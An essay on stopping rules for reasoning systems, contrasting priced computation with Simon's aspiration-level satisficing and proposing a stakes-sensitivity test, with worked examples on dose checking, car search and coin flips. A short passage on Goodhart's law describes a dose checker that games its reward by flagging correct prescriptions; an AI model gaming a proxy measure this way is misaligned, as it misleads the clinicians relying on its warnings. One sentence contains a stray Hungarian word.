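# Stakes sensitivity as a test of two stopping rules: priced computation and aspiration levels

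## Two rules for when to stop thinking

Any system that reasons before it acts needs a stopping rule, a way to decide when it has reasoned enough. Suppose a language model has to check an order for 270 milligrams of a drug for a child who weighs 18 kilograms, where the guideline is 15 milligrams per kilogram. The model gets this problem once in a pharmacology quiz, where a wrong answer loses a point, and once on a hospital ward, where a nurse will give the child whatever dose the model approves. The arithmetic is the same both times, but whether the model puts the same effort into it depends on its stopping rule.

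Suppose that one pass through the calculation leaves a 3 percent chance of a mistake, and that a second pass would reduce this to 1 percent. Suppose also that the time and computing needed for the second pass count as a loss of 0.05 quiz points. On the quiz, the second pass saves only 0.02 points on average, so a model that weighs the gain against the loss stops after one pass. On the ward, if a mistake is a thousand times worse, the second pass saves 20 points on average, so the same model keeps checking. A model with a fixed standard, such as answering as soon as it is 95 percent sure, stops after one pass in both settings.

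The *stakes* (S) of a decision are how much worse a wrong decision is than a right one, measured in the units used to score the system. They are 1 point on the quiz and 1,000 on the ward. The *price of computation* (c) is how much one more unit of thinking subtracts from the score. A unit might be a second, a step of search or, for a language model, a token (the word or piece of a word it produces at each step). *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) defines the *value of computation* as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the deliberation. *Priced stopping* means stopping when the expected improvement from the next unit of thinking is less than c.

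An *aspiration level* is a standard of adequacy, such as the 95 percent above, and search ends at the first option or answer that meets it. Stopping there, without weighing what further search might bring, is *satisficing*. Some later writers have stretched that word to cover rules that trade benefits against costs, which blurs the distinction between the two rules. *Maximizing*, by contrast, usually means choosing the best of all the available options, and a strict maximizer ignores the cost of search. Priced stopping also maximizes, but it maximizes the quality of the decision minus the cost of reaching it.

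### Where the aspiration level comes from

Mid-twentieth-century economists mostly treated people as maximizers. Their "economic man", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes him, has complete information about his options, foresees the consequences of each, and can work out which is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) replied that there was no evidence that people perform such calculations in situations of any complexity. He wanted a procedure that an organism with limited knowledge and computing power could carry out.

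Simon's main simplification was to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones instead of ranking them all. In his example, a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable counts any offer above that as satisfactory and any offer below it as unsatisfactory. The $15,000 is the seller's aspiration level. This sorting treats offers of $16,000 and $25,000 alike, although the második is better. Simon had several answers to this objection, the simplest being that the seller may never have both offers at once. Offers often come one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next, so he takes the first satisfactory one. Simon added in a footnote that searching for satisfactory outcomes is also convenient because the searcher never has to estimate the cost of additional information.

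Simon considered weighing the cost of search against its payoff. If both were measurable in the same units, he wrote, one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence, and call one organism more rational than another for holding out longer. He set the idea aside because organisms do not in general know these costs, which leaves open what a system that did know them would do. An appendix on the house sale makes the same point with a calculation. The ideal acceptance price on a given day equals what the seller can expect to receive if he refuses today and chooses well from then on, but to calculate it he needs almost complete information about the probabilities of all later offers. A seller without that information starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it as offers come in. Simon thought this was the sort of rationality that people can manage.

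Simon expected an aspiration level to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and to fall when they are hard to find. His sketch adjusts the level for the ease of the search but not for the stakes of the choice. He introduced the name a year later, in a 1956 sequel, writing that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not, in general, "optimize."

### Where priced computation comes from

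The idea of pricing thought grew out of a problem in the theory of maximizing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces a 1967 example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which someone has to bet money on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from things the person already knows, so the theory requires them to compute it before they bet, even when the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that the attempt would end in paradox, but he could not prove it.

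Another statistician, I. J. Good, had already proposed making that room. His 1952 paper, *Rational Decisions*, grew out of a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, credit it with distinguishing two types of rationality. Type I follows the axioms of decision theory whatever the inference costs, and Type II takes the costs of reasoning into account. Good returned to the subject in 1968 with a plan for computer chess, where a program has to decide which lines of play to search further.

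Computer scientists turned the idea into a working method in the 1980s. Horvitz, in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), presented it as an alternative to satisficing. He complained that most work on reasoning with limited resources had focused on simple satisficing methods, which might fall far short of what a more careful analysis could achieve. He added that the losses may be especially large when the stakes are high. A stakes test rests on the same intuition, that a fixed standard of adequacy does the most harm where errors are most serious, because the standard doesn't change with how serious they are.

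The medical example of Horvitz and colleagues shows the priced rule at work. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. She may have mild respiratory distress or respiratory failure, and the program has to recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. A needless ventilator can lead to a long hospital stay and a high risk of fatal pneumonia, while untreated respiratory failure can lead to cardiac arrest. The program computes upper and lower bounds on the probability of respiratory failure and gradually narrows them. In a typical run on the hardware of the time, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds. The ventilator is the better choice above a certain threshold probability, so more computing is useful only to the extent that it might move the program's estimate across that threshold. The program keeps computing while the expected value of doing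 so is positive after subtracting the harm of delay, then makes its recommendation.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald made this kind of reasoning about reasoning into a general theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and in a book, *Do the Right Thing*. Liu's *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (1999), a short summary of one chapter of the book, lists two situations in which a system should not compute: when the time it takes outweighs the gain, and when the result cannot make a difference. Because of the second condition, high stakes give a system that uses priced computation a reason to think longer only while more thinking might change what it does. A model that has found the ordered dose to be ten times too high has no reason to work out the correct dose to another decimal place before it raises the alarm, however much the child's safety matters.

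A system that prices computation must spend some of its effort estimating the value of its next thought. Horvitz and colleagues acknowledged that this overhead can be significant, and suggested that designers might work out control strategies in advance and store them. Such a system would no longer weigh the benefits of more thinking against the drawbacks while deciding, although its stored strategies would come from such a comparison. An observer who sees only when the system stops may find it hard to tell from a satisficer.

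### Why ordinary behavior does not separate the rules

Satisficers and priced reasoners both stop short of an exhaustive search, so stopping early doesn't show which rule a system follows. Simon observed that a chess player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without asking whether another move also leads to mate. This is satisficing, because the player takes the first option that is good enough. A priced rule recommends the same choice, because a second forced mate is worth no more than the first and finding it takes effort. Simon also estimated that sixteen moves in the middle game, eight for each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, and that a search for clearly won positions could cut the lines examined to fewer than 100. A reduction that large is compatible with either rule. Horvitz and colleagues similarly found that the intensive-care program could cross the decision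 threshold well before it had finished computing the probability.

Whether a system thinks longer about harder problems also doesn't show which rule it follows. A satisficer needs more steps to reach its standard on a hard problem. A priced reasoner will often take more steps too, because a short attempt leaves a good deal of error to remove. Oh and Gobet describe a method, from work by De Sabbata and colleagues in 2024, that trains language models with a price on every token of reasoning. The resulting models write longer chains of reasoning for harder problems. We know the price is there because the researchers put it into the training objective. Someone who saw only the lengths of the chains could explain them equally well by a fixed level of confidence that takes longer to reach on harder problems.

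Giving up doesn't show which rule a reasoner follows either. A priced reasoner abandons a problem when it expects too little from further work. A satisficer whose aspiration level falls after repeated failure, as Simon expected, will also eventually settle for an answer it would have rejected earlier. Both rules can therefore explain quick answers to easy questions, long work on difficult ones, and occasionally giving up. None of these observations involves changing how much the answer matters while keeping the problem the same.

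### The proposed test

The test is to make the consequences of a wrong answer worse, while keeping the difficulty of the problem, the price of computation and the wording the same, and measure how much the system thinks. A system that prices its computation should think longer, while a system that stops at a fixed aspiration level should think as long as before.

The size of the change is the system's *stakes sensitivity*. The quiz and the ward illustrate the comparison but would make a poor experiment, because they differ in much more than how bad a mistake would be. The price of computation is especially hard to hold constant in real emergencies. For the woman in intensive care, a slow decision is dangerous as well as a wrong one, so a priced reasoner might well think for less time about her than about a textbook case. The word "fixed" also matters, because a designer could set an aspiration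 level on the expected loss (the stakes multiplied by the probability of error), and such a system would respond to the stakes without weighing the price of computation.

The answer matters to a family of arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. People can rarely write down exactly what they want from a system, so they train it on a measure that stands in for the goal. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that such a measure tends to stop tracking the goal under heavy optimization. A hospital that rewards its dose checker for the number of errors it flags may get useful warnings at first, then a flood of warnings about correct prescriptions as the checker gets better at raising the number. Some of these arguments assume that a very capable system will push an imperfect goal to extremes, where little of what people wanted survives. One reply is that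 trained neural networks don't push anything to extremes, because they stop at good enough. If they stop because they have met a fixed standard, they should stop at the same point when more is at stake. But if they stop because the likely gain has so far been too small to justify further computation, their moderation depends on the stakes they have met and how much computation further search took. A system that settles for a passable answer on a quiz may then search much harder when the reward for doing so is large.

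## How a priced rule responds to stakes

Suppose that each further pass, like the second, removes two-thirds of the remaining risk of a mistake. A priced rule then makes the dose checker run seven passes on the ward and one on the quiz, although the stakes on the ward are a thousand times higher. On the ward, the third pass saves 6.7 points on average, the fourth 2.2, and the seventh about 0.08, which is still more than the 0.05 points deducted for each pass. An eighth would save less than 0.03 points, so the model stops after the seventh. How strongly a priced reasoner responds to stakes depends on how quickly further thinking reduces its errors.

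### The stopping point

A simple way to describe this is exponential decay, where each step of thinking removes the same share of whatever error remains:

p(t) = p₀·exp(−kt)

Here p₀ is the chance of error before any thinking, t is the number of steps, and k is the *returns to thinking*, or how fast error falls with each step. When k is 0.1, a step removes about a tenth of the remaining error, and seven steps roughly halve it.

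A priced rule chooses t to minimize the total expected loss, S·p(t) + c·t, where S·p(t) is the stakes times the chance of error and c·t is the price of the steps taken. Statisticians call this weighted sum of error and delay the Bayes risk. *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs* (Pirrone, Stafford and Marshall, 2014) traces it to Wald and Wolfowitz. A reward that penalizes each token a language model generates during training has much the same form.

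One more step reduces the expected loss from errors by about S·k·p(t) and adds c to the cost. The step is worth taking while the reduction is larger than c, so the rule stops when the two are equal. Solving for t gives

t* = (1/k)·ln(S·k·p₀/c)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If S·k·p₀ is no larger than c, even the first step costs more than it is worth, and t* is zero. Otherwise, the error left at stopping is c/(S·k).

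Take a problem where the system starts with an even chance of being wrong (p₀ = 0.5), with k = 0.1 and c = 0.01. The best stopping points at three levels of stakes are:

| Stakes (S) | Steps of thinking | Chance of error left | Expected loss from error | Cost of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 39.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 62.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.62 |

Each tenfold rise in the stakes adds 23 steps, because cutting the error tenfold takes 23 steps wherever the system starts. The number of steps therefore grows with the logarithm of the stakes, and the percentage increase from each tenfold rise shrinks. Going from stakes of 1 to 10 more than doubles the number of steps, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 37 percent. At stakes of 0.2 or less, the system takes no steps, so a test that compared stakes of 0.02 and 0.2 would find no response.

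The expected loss from error is the same in every row because the priced rule lowers the chance of error just enough to offset the higher stakes. A satisficer that aimed for an expected loss of 0.1 would stop at the same points. A system that always stops at 90 percent confidence would do as well as the priced rule at stakes of 1. At stakes of 100, it would still stop after 16.1 steps and lose an average of 10 points to mistakes, while the priced rule's total loss from mistakes and computation is 0.72.

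### Where exponential decay comes from

Exponential decay is a reasonable assumption when each step brings new evidence. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, studied programs that choose between options by randomly simulating each one's outcomes. They proved an upper limit on the chance that further simulations will change which option looks best, and this limit falls exponentially with the number of simulations already run. The rate depends on the square of the gap between the options' average results, so options with similar averages take much longer to tell apart.

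A smaller example, similar to one in their paper, uses a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time. Someone has to work out which side by flipping it until one side is ahead by a chosen number. If she waits for a lead of two, she needs 3.6 flips on average and is right 80 percent of the time. A lead of three takes 7 flips and makes her right 89 percent of the time, and a lead of four takes 10.6 flips for 94 percent. Each increase in the lead removes almost half of the remaining error and adds about three and a half flips, so the error decays almost exponentially with the average number of flips.

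Stopping at a chosen lead is also the best kind of rule for this problem. *Chapter 4. Applications. Markov Models*, from a set of notes on optimal stopping, considers a choice between two hypotheses where each observation costs c and each kind of error has its own fixed loss. The best rule keeps observing while the probability of one hypothesis lies between two limits. The limits are further apart when the stakes are higher. If a flip costs 0.01, the best lead to stop at is four at stakes of 1, eight at stakes of 10, and eleven at stakes of 100. The average number of flips rises from 10.6 to 23.8 to 33.

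These are averages, so a priced reasoner can by chance think longer on one low-stakes run than on one high-stakes run. Heads and tails may keep canceling out, and Hay and colleagues point out that in such problems no fixed number of computations is certain to be enough, although the average number is always finite.

### Stakes relative to price

The formula for t* depends on the stakes and the price only through their ratio, S/c. Raising the stakes from 1 to 10 at a price of 0.01 gives 39.1 steps, and so does cutting the price to 0.001 at stakes of 1. Raising both tenfold leaves the stopping point unchanged. Baker, Griffith and Lepora (2022), in *Degenerate boundaries for multiple-alternative decisions*, use the same ratio in a model of how people and animals choose between several options. Each unit of time costs c and each error costs W, and they look for the best stopping boundary for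 a given c/W.

This makes sense, since changing every amount from dollars to cents should not change anyone's decision. But it also means we can't tell from thinking time alone how much weight a system gives to errors. A system that thinks for a long time may give them great weight, or it may put a low price on computation. The price can also cover more than internal reasoning. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, compares benefits with costs in this way for reasoning, tool use, gathering evidence and checking results, all of which add to the time a task takes.

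The ratio also limits how much a priced reasoner should think. Hay and colleagues proved that the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information (what it would be worth to learn the right answer at once) divided by the price of a computation. In the example with p₀ = 0.5, perfect information is worth half the stakes, so the limit is 50 steps at stakes of 1 and 5,000 at stakes of 100. The best stopping points, 16.1 and 62.1 steps, are well below these limits. The limit rises in proportion to the stakes, but the benefit of each further step decays exponentially, so most of the extra steps are worth less than their price.

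### Searching among options

Sometimes thinking means looking for a good option instead of reducing doubt about one answer. For example, a buyer may have many used cars to choose from. Each car has a quality between 0 and 1, which she learns only by inspecting it, and each inspection costs q. The stakes, S, are the difference in value to her between the best possible car and the worst, so a car of quality u is worth S·u.

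Dean (2017), in *Search and Satisficing*, solves this kind of problem by working backwards. Suppose only one car remains uninspected. The buyer can still go back to the best car so far if the last one turns out worse, so only the possible improvement matters. She should look if the expected improvement is worth more than q. The expected improvement shrinks as her best car so far gets better, so there is some quality, u*, at which it is worth exactly q. She should look if her best car so far is below u* and buy it if it is above.

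Now suppose two cars remain. If her best car is below u*, one more inspection is worth its cost, so she should continue. If it is above u*, she will stop after the next car whatever it is like, and that inspection is not worth its cost, so she should stop now. The same argument applies with any number of cars left. The best rule is to buy the first car better than u*, where q/S equals the expected excess over u*. McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, derived the same condition for an unemployed worker deciding which wage to accept.

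If the qualities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected excess over u* is (1 − u*)²/2, which gives

u* = 1 − √(2q/S)

as long as q is no more than half of S. With q = 0.02 and S = 1, the threshold is 0.8. A buyer whose best car is exactly that good has a 20 percent chance of finding a better one next, and it would be better by 0.1 on average, so the next inspection is worth 0.02, exactly what it costs. One car in five is above the threshold, so she expects to inspect five cars. If the stakes rise to 4, the threshold moves to 0.9 and she expects to inspect ten.

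At either level of stakes, this buyer looks like one of Simon's satisficers. Dean makes the same point, and presents satisficing as a rule that can be optimal, but only if the buyer already knows how quality varies and learns nothing more about it as she searches. Unlike a fixed aspiration level, her threshold moves when the stakes or the search cost changes.

Dean also reports an experiment that varied how much effort search took. People chose among sums written out in words, such as "four plus eight minus four", and each option was worth the value of its sum. Longer sums took more effort to work out, and people settled for less. With ten options, their estimated threshold fell from 9.54 for sums with three operations to 6.36 for sums with seven. The theory predicts this drop. Thresholds were also higher when people had more options, which the theory does not predict.

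Fourfold stakes double the search in the car example, which is a stronger response than in the exponential-error model. The response would be larger still if quality had no ceiling. If better cars became steadily rarer but there was always a better one somewhere (an exponential distribution, with an average quality of 1), then at the same search cost of 0.02 the buyer would expect to inspect 50 cars at stakes of 1 and 200 at stakes of 4, in direct proportion to the stakes. All these searchers weigh stakes against cost correctly and differ only in what further search can offer. A small response in a test therefore does not mean that a system gives little weight to the stakes.

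### When a perfect optimizer does not respond

A priced rule that works perfectly may still show no stakes sensitivity. One case is when more thinking no longer reduces error. If a model has never learned the guideline for a drug and cannot look it up, repeating the calculation a hundred times may not help, because each pass starts from the same wrong number. In the formula, k is then zero, and no level of stakes makes another step worthwhile. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* describes the same pattern in decisions about noisy signals. The best policy gathers the most evidence when the signal is weak but still informative. It gathers little or none before guessing when there is no signal, and only a little when the signal is very clear.

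High stakes also have no effect when every action has the same consequence. Pirrone and colleagues give the example of an animal choosing between two equally good food items. Neither choice is a mistake, so the animal should take either one as quickly as possible, however valuable the food is. A quiz that pays a million dollars for any answer has zero stakes, because no answer is worse than another. Similarly, if every car on the lot becomes $10,000 more valuable to the buyer, her threshold rises by $10,000 but she inspects no more cars than before.

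A hard limit on computation can hide a response to stakes. If the system in the first example can take no more than 30 steps, it will take 16.1 at stakes of 1 and all 30 at stakes of both 10 and 100. Comparing the two higher levels would show no difference, although the system would have taken more steps at both without the limit. Hay and colleagues ran some of their experiments with a fixed number of simulations that every program used up, and noted that this made when to stop irrelevant.

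The price of computation may also rise in proportion to the stakes, which leaves S/c unchanged. Hay and colleagues modified a program that plays Go so that it could stop a search early and save the unused simulations for later moves. They gave each simulation a fixed price, chosen by trial. With 10,000 simulations per move, the program won 64 percent of its games against a standard search method. The true price of a simulation is the value it would have had on a later move. If the whole game becomes ten times more important, simulations become ten times more valuable on every move, so the program should distribute them as before. It should search longer on a move only if that move becomes more important than the others.

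Delay can work in the same way. Suppose someone selling a house pays nothing to wait for another offer, but each wait reduces the value of a sale to her by 10 percent. If offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, she should accept the first one above about 0.63, which takes 2.7 offers on average. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the threshold rises to 6.3, but the average is still 2.7 offers, because the 10 percent loss grows in proportion to the offers. *Reward Pays the Cost of Noise Reduction in Motor and Cognitive Control* makes the related point that when people's rewards lose value with delay, a larger reward increases the time pressure, although it also makes precision more worthwhile.

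### Looking one step ahead

The discussion so far assumes that the system knows how much further thinking will help, but in practice it has to estimate this. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the full definition from Russell and Wefald's theory, where the value of a computation also includes the gains and costs of the best sequence of computations that could follow it. To apply this definition exactly, the system would have to plan all the thinking it might do later, depending on how each step turns out. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains that this is intractable, partly because finding the best sequence of thoughts is itself a heavy computation that would need another level of reasoning to manage it.

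In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald used a shortcut they called the single-step assumption, which values each computation as if it were the last one before acting. Rules that look only one step ahead are called *myopic*. Russell and Wefald acknowledged that the assumption was untenable in general, but in the board game Othello their program soundly beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions.

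The myopic rule gives the right answer in the exponential-error model because each step is worth less than the one before, so if the next step isn't worth its cost, no later one will be either. The rule is also exact for a seller who can go back to earlier offers, as the course notes *1B Optimal Stopping* point out. It fails when one step alone wouldn't change the decision but several together would.

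The coin example shows how badly the myopic rule can fail. After one flip that comes up heads, the person is two-thirds confident that the coin favors heads. Another head would make her more confident, and a tail would bring her back to even odds, where heads is still as good a guess as tails. Neither result gives her a reason to change her answer, so the second flip, taken alone, is worth nothing at any stakes. If a flip costs 0.01, the myopic rule stops after one flip whether the stakes are 1, 10 or 100, and it is wrong a third of the time. At stakes of 100, its average loss is about 33 points. Flipping until one side leads by eleven would reduce that to less than 0.4, including the cost of the flips.

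Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the myopic rule continues, the best rule continues too, so a myopic system may stop too early but never too late. They also tested the myopic rule on a choice among 25 options with unknown chances of success. As the cost per simulation, c, fell, the rule's results stopped improving because it quickly reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice. Lowering c has the same effect on S/c as raising the stakes, so higher stakes would not have kept the rule from stopping there either. In a stakes test on this problem, a system that puts a price on every step could look exactly like one with a fixed aspiration level.

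Hay and colleagues designed a rule that looks further ahead. It considers any number of further simulations, but of only one option at a time, and it did much better than the myopic rule on the same problem. However, the work needed to calculate when to stop grows with the square of S/c, so raising the stakes tenfold requires about a hundred times as much of it. They judged this worthwhile when each simulation takes a lot of computation or when the decision is critical.

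## How aspiration-level rules respond to stakes

A satisficer can pass the stakes test, although a priced rule can fail it, as the myopic coin-flipper does. Suppose the hospital sets the dose checker to stop once its expected loss is no more than 0.05 points. On the quiz, the expected loss after one pass is 0.03 points, so the model stops. On the ward, the expected loss is 30 points after one pass and first falls below 0.05 after the seventh, so the model runs seven passes. The priced rule led to the same number of passes in each setting, but this rule does not use the price of a pass. Whether a satisficer responds to stakes depends on what its aspiration level measures.

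### A fixed standard of quality

The simplest satisficer stops when its chance of error is at most 0.1. In the exponential-error example, where the chance of error starts at 0.5 and k is 0.1, this takes 16.1 steps at any stakes. The priced rule takes the same number of steps at stakes of 1, so a single observation there can't distinguish the two rules, but raising or lowering the stakes can. At stakes of 0.2, where the priced rule does not start, the satisficer uses 0.16 points of computation to save 0.08 points.

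This insensitivity is typical of satisficing. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) gives the example of someone booking a hotel room who wants to pay less than $150, stay within five miles of a conference, and have at least three stars and a continental breakfast. She ignores anything her conditions leave out, such as a rewards program. Likewise, a fixed standard of quality leaves out the stakes, so they have no effect on it.

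The units of the standard also matter, because a satisficer whose standard is for worth rather than quality can search less when more is at stake. The car buyer who accepts any car of quality 0.8 or better expects to inspect five cars, however much quality is worth to her. If she instead wants a car worth at least 0.8 to her, where worth is quality multiplied by the stakes, she still expects to inspect five at stakes of 1. At stakes of 4, she accepts any car of quality 0.2 or better and expects to inspect only 1.25. Simon's house seller would also search less if every offer doubled and he still wanted $15,000.

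### A standard of expected loss

The satisficer in the hospital example has an *expected-loss aspiration*. It stops when S·p(t) is at most some level L. With exponential decay, this happens after

t = (1/k)·ln(S·p₀/L)

steps. The priced rule's stopping point, (1/k)·ln(S·k·p₀/c), is the same whenever L equals c/k. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.01, c/k is 0.1, which is why a satisficer that tolerates an expected loss of 0.1 matches the priced rule's 16.1, 39.1 and 62.1 steps at stakes of 1, 10 and 100.

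The satisficer can pass the test even if its aspiration level is wrong. If L is 0.05, the satisficer takes 23.0, 46.1 and 69.1 steps. It takes more steps than the priced rule at every level of stakes, but each tenfold rise still adds 23 steps. The main logical weakness of the stakes test is that a positive result shows only that the stakes affect when the system stops. The system may still ignore the price of computation.

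Simon's 1955 paper suggests a similar rule for actions with several possible outcomes, in which the aspiration level is a minimum guaranteed payoff. Simon had informally given students and friends a problem in which one option promised either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the probability. They were reluctant to choose among the given options and tried to invent others that depended less on chance, as someone who insists on a minimum payoff would. Higher stakes push the worst outcome of a risky option below her minimum, so she keeps looking for other options without working out whether the search is worth the effort.

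The exact match with pricing depends on exponential decay. In the car example, suppose the satisficing buyer accepts the first car whose value to her is within 0.2 of the best possible car's. She expects to inspect 5 cars at stakes of 1 and 20 at stakes of 4, while the priced buyer expects to inspect 5 and 10. Here the satisficing buyer responds more strongly to stakes than the priced buyer, so a strong response is not evidence of pricing either.

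The two rules respond differently when the returns to thinking or the price of computation changes. The table shows how many steps each takes at stakes of 1, with an aspiration level of 0.1.

| Returns to thinking (k) | Price per step (c) | Priced rule | Expected-loss satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 18.3 | 32.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 161 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 9.2 | 16.1 |
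| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 16.1 |

When k falls from 0.1 to 0.05, each step does about half as much good, so the satisficer needs twice as many to reach its standard. The priced rule takes only two more steps and stops with a 20 percent chance of error. When k is 0.01, the satisficer spends 1.61 points on computation to reduce its expected loss by 0.4. The priced rule takes no steps, because even the first would reduce expected loss by only half the step's price. At stakes of 1 and a price of 0.01, the priced rule never takes more than 18.4 steps, whatever the value of k.

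Raising the price c makes only the priced rule stop sooner, because c does not appear in the satisficer's formula. On the ward, if the price per pass were a full point instead of 0.05, the priced dose checker would stop after four passes and the satisficer would still run seven. A positive stakes test therefore needs a follow-up test that changes the price while holding the stakes fixed.

### Aspirations that adapt

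A satisficer whose standard never changes would work forever on a problem that more thinking cannot solve. If its aspirations fell, as Simon described, it could stop. He also described a second response, looking for options the searcher had not considered. He thought that the more persistent the organism, the more it would widen its search instead of lowering its standard.

Suppose a satisficer holds out for a 10 percent chance of error for 20 steps, then accepts one more percentage point of error with each further step. It still takes 16.1 steps when k is 0.1, but takes 24.6 when k is 0.05 and 42.6 when k is 0.01, and gives up after 60 when k is zero. In this respect it is more like the priced rule than a satisficer with a fixed standard is. However, it works on a hopeless problem for a while before giving up, while a priced reasoner that already knows k does not start. Raising the stakes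 doesn't change when it stops, because its standard is still one of quality.

The same impatience can apply to expected loss. If the satisficer requires an expected loss of at most 0.1 for the first 20 steps, then raises that limit by 0.01 with each further step, it takes 16.1, 31.5 and 48.6 steps at stakes of 1, 10 and 100. It passes the stakes test, though it responds less than the priced rule does, and it also gives up on hopeless problems.

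Changing the rewards can also move an adaptive standard. Napel (2002) studied two players who repeatedly play a simple bargaining game. Each player repeats his last action if its payoff met his aspiration level, and otherwise changes it with some probability. Payoffs above his aspiration level raise it, and payoffs below it lower it. If the car buyer's standard adapted in this way, a rise in stakes from 1 to 4 would at first make her accept almost any car, so a test soon after the change would show that she searched less. As her standard caught up with the new values, she would become choosier. If it settled at four times its old level, she would go back to inspecting five cars, and a test at that point would show no response to the stakes.

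The economist Selten (1996), in *Aspiration Adaptation Theory*, gave a more formal account of adjustable aspirations, which he and Sauermann had first published in 1962. In this theory, people have several goals and no utility function that combines them into one score. In a lecture, Selten gave the example of a firm that wants both profit and market share. The firm has a separate scale of aspiration levels for each goal and no exchange rate between them, because the two are not really comparable.

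Selten's goals can include the resources used in making the decision and the risk involved, so a satisficer can respond to the price of computation as well as to stakes. Suppose a system wants an error of at most 10 percent and spends at most 0.2 points on thinking. At a price of 0.01 per step, the limit allows 20 steps, and the system needs only 16.1. If the price doubles, the limit allows only 10, so the system stops at 10, close to the priced rule's 9.2. But it never compares the price of computation with its benefit. When k is 0.01, at the original price, it spends its full 0.2 points to reduce the chance of error from 50 to 41 percent, while the priced rule does not start.

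### Whether satisficing is optimizing with search costs

If an expected-loss satisficer always set L equal to c/k, it would stop where the priced rule does, whatever the stakes, the price of computation or the returns to thinking. One could say that it was pricing its computation and expressing the result as an aspiration level. Some economists treat satisficing in general this way, regarding an aspiration level as the solution to a larger optimization problem that includes the cost of search. Conlisk, in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, traces the phrase "optimal imperfection" for such a solution to Baumol and Quandt in 1964, whose condition for it is the same as the priced rule's.

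The buyer choosing among used cars fits this view well because her best strategy is itself a threshold rule. Bhatia, He and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Models of Optimal Sequential Search with Recall*, argue that satisficing and optimal search describe the same behavior in problems like this, with optimal search describing what the searcher is trying to achieve and satisficing describing the steps she follows. People in their experiments stopped earlier than they would have under the strategy with the highest average payoff, but their choices were consistent with optimal search after the researchers allowed for risk aversion, mental effort and occasional mistakes.

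With enough allowances, almost any behavior can count as optimal. Conlisk complains that economists often start with an empirical finding and work backwards to a form of utility maximization that fits it. In the exponential-error example, a satisficer with a fixed standard takes 16.1 steps at stakes of both 1 and 100. Someone could still call this priced stopping by saying that the price of computation was 0.01 in the first case and 1 in the second. If satisficing is just optimizing with search costs, no result of the stakes test could show that a system ignores those costs, so the test can only measure how they vary. To avoid this, a researcher has to measure the price independently, or estimate it at one level of stakes and use it to predict behavior at another.

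Simon agreed that aspiration levels could themselves be the result of a rational process. He wrote that the two viewpoints were not "completely different, much less antithetical", since an organism might have a whole hierarchy of rational mechanisms. But he objected that organisms usually lack the knowledge to calculate the best level. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, develop this objection by distinguishing between kinds of decision. When someone knows all the options, all the possible outcomes and their probabilities, satisficing usually falls short of the optimum. But some problems are too large for anyone to find the best answer, such as chess, which has about 10¹²⁰ possible games. In others, nobody can list everything that might happen. Satisficing can outperform more complicated methods in both situations.

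The exponential-error example shows how this can happen. Suppose k is 0.05, but a system believes it is 0.1 and uses the priced formula to choose the number of steps in advance. At stakes of 100, it stops after 62.1 steps and loses 2.86 points on average, including the points deducted for thinking. With the correct k, it would have taken 110.4 steps and lost 1.30. An expected-loss satisficer with a level of 0.1 does almost as well without knowing k, taking 124.3 steps and losing 1.34. But it needs an accurate estimate of its own chance of error at each step, and it would do much worse if returns to thinking were so low that the problem was not worth attempting.

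If Simon is right about what decision makers know, a system that fails the stakes test may still be well designed, because a fixed standard may be a sensible response to not knowing how much further thinking will help.

### The cost of deciding how much to think

Even a system that knows S, k and c has to do work to calculate the best stopping point, and more work to decide whether that calculation is worthwhile. Conlisk calls the original decision P and the problem of how much effort to spend on it F(P). Deciding how much effort to spend on F(P) is a further problem, F²(P), and the sequence continues without end. He asks why someone who cannot solve P should be able to solve F(P), which is often more complicated.

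In the exponential-error example, suppose calculating the best stopping point uses up 0.05 points. At stakes of 2, stopping there saves 0.03 points compared with stopping at a 10 percent chance of error, so it is better to keep the fixed standard. At stakes of 10, it saves 0.67 points, so the calculation is worthwhile. The break-even point is at stakes of about 2.4. A system given this figure would behave like a satisficer below it and like a priced reasoner above it, and a test that only raised the stakes from 1 to 2 would find no response. Finding the break-even point also takes computation, which the example doesn't count.

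Mongin, in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, gives the example of a firm that hires programmers, at the same wage as everyone else, to work out how much it should produce at each possible wage. Suppose a rule costs more to implement the more levels of output it prescribes. At the current wage, the firm would do just as well with a fixed level of output that happened to be right, and would spend less on programming. But it would need another rule to choose the right fixed level for each wage, and the same argument applies to that rule. Unless the best output is the same at every wage, the regress never reaches an answer.

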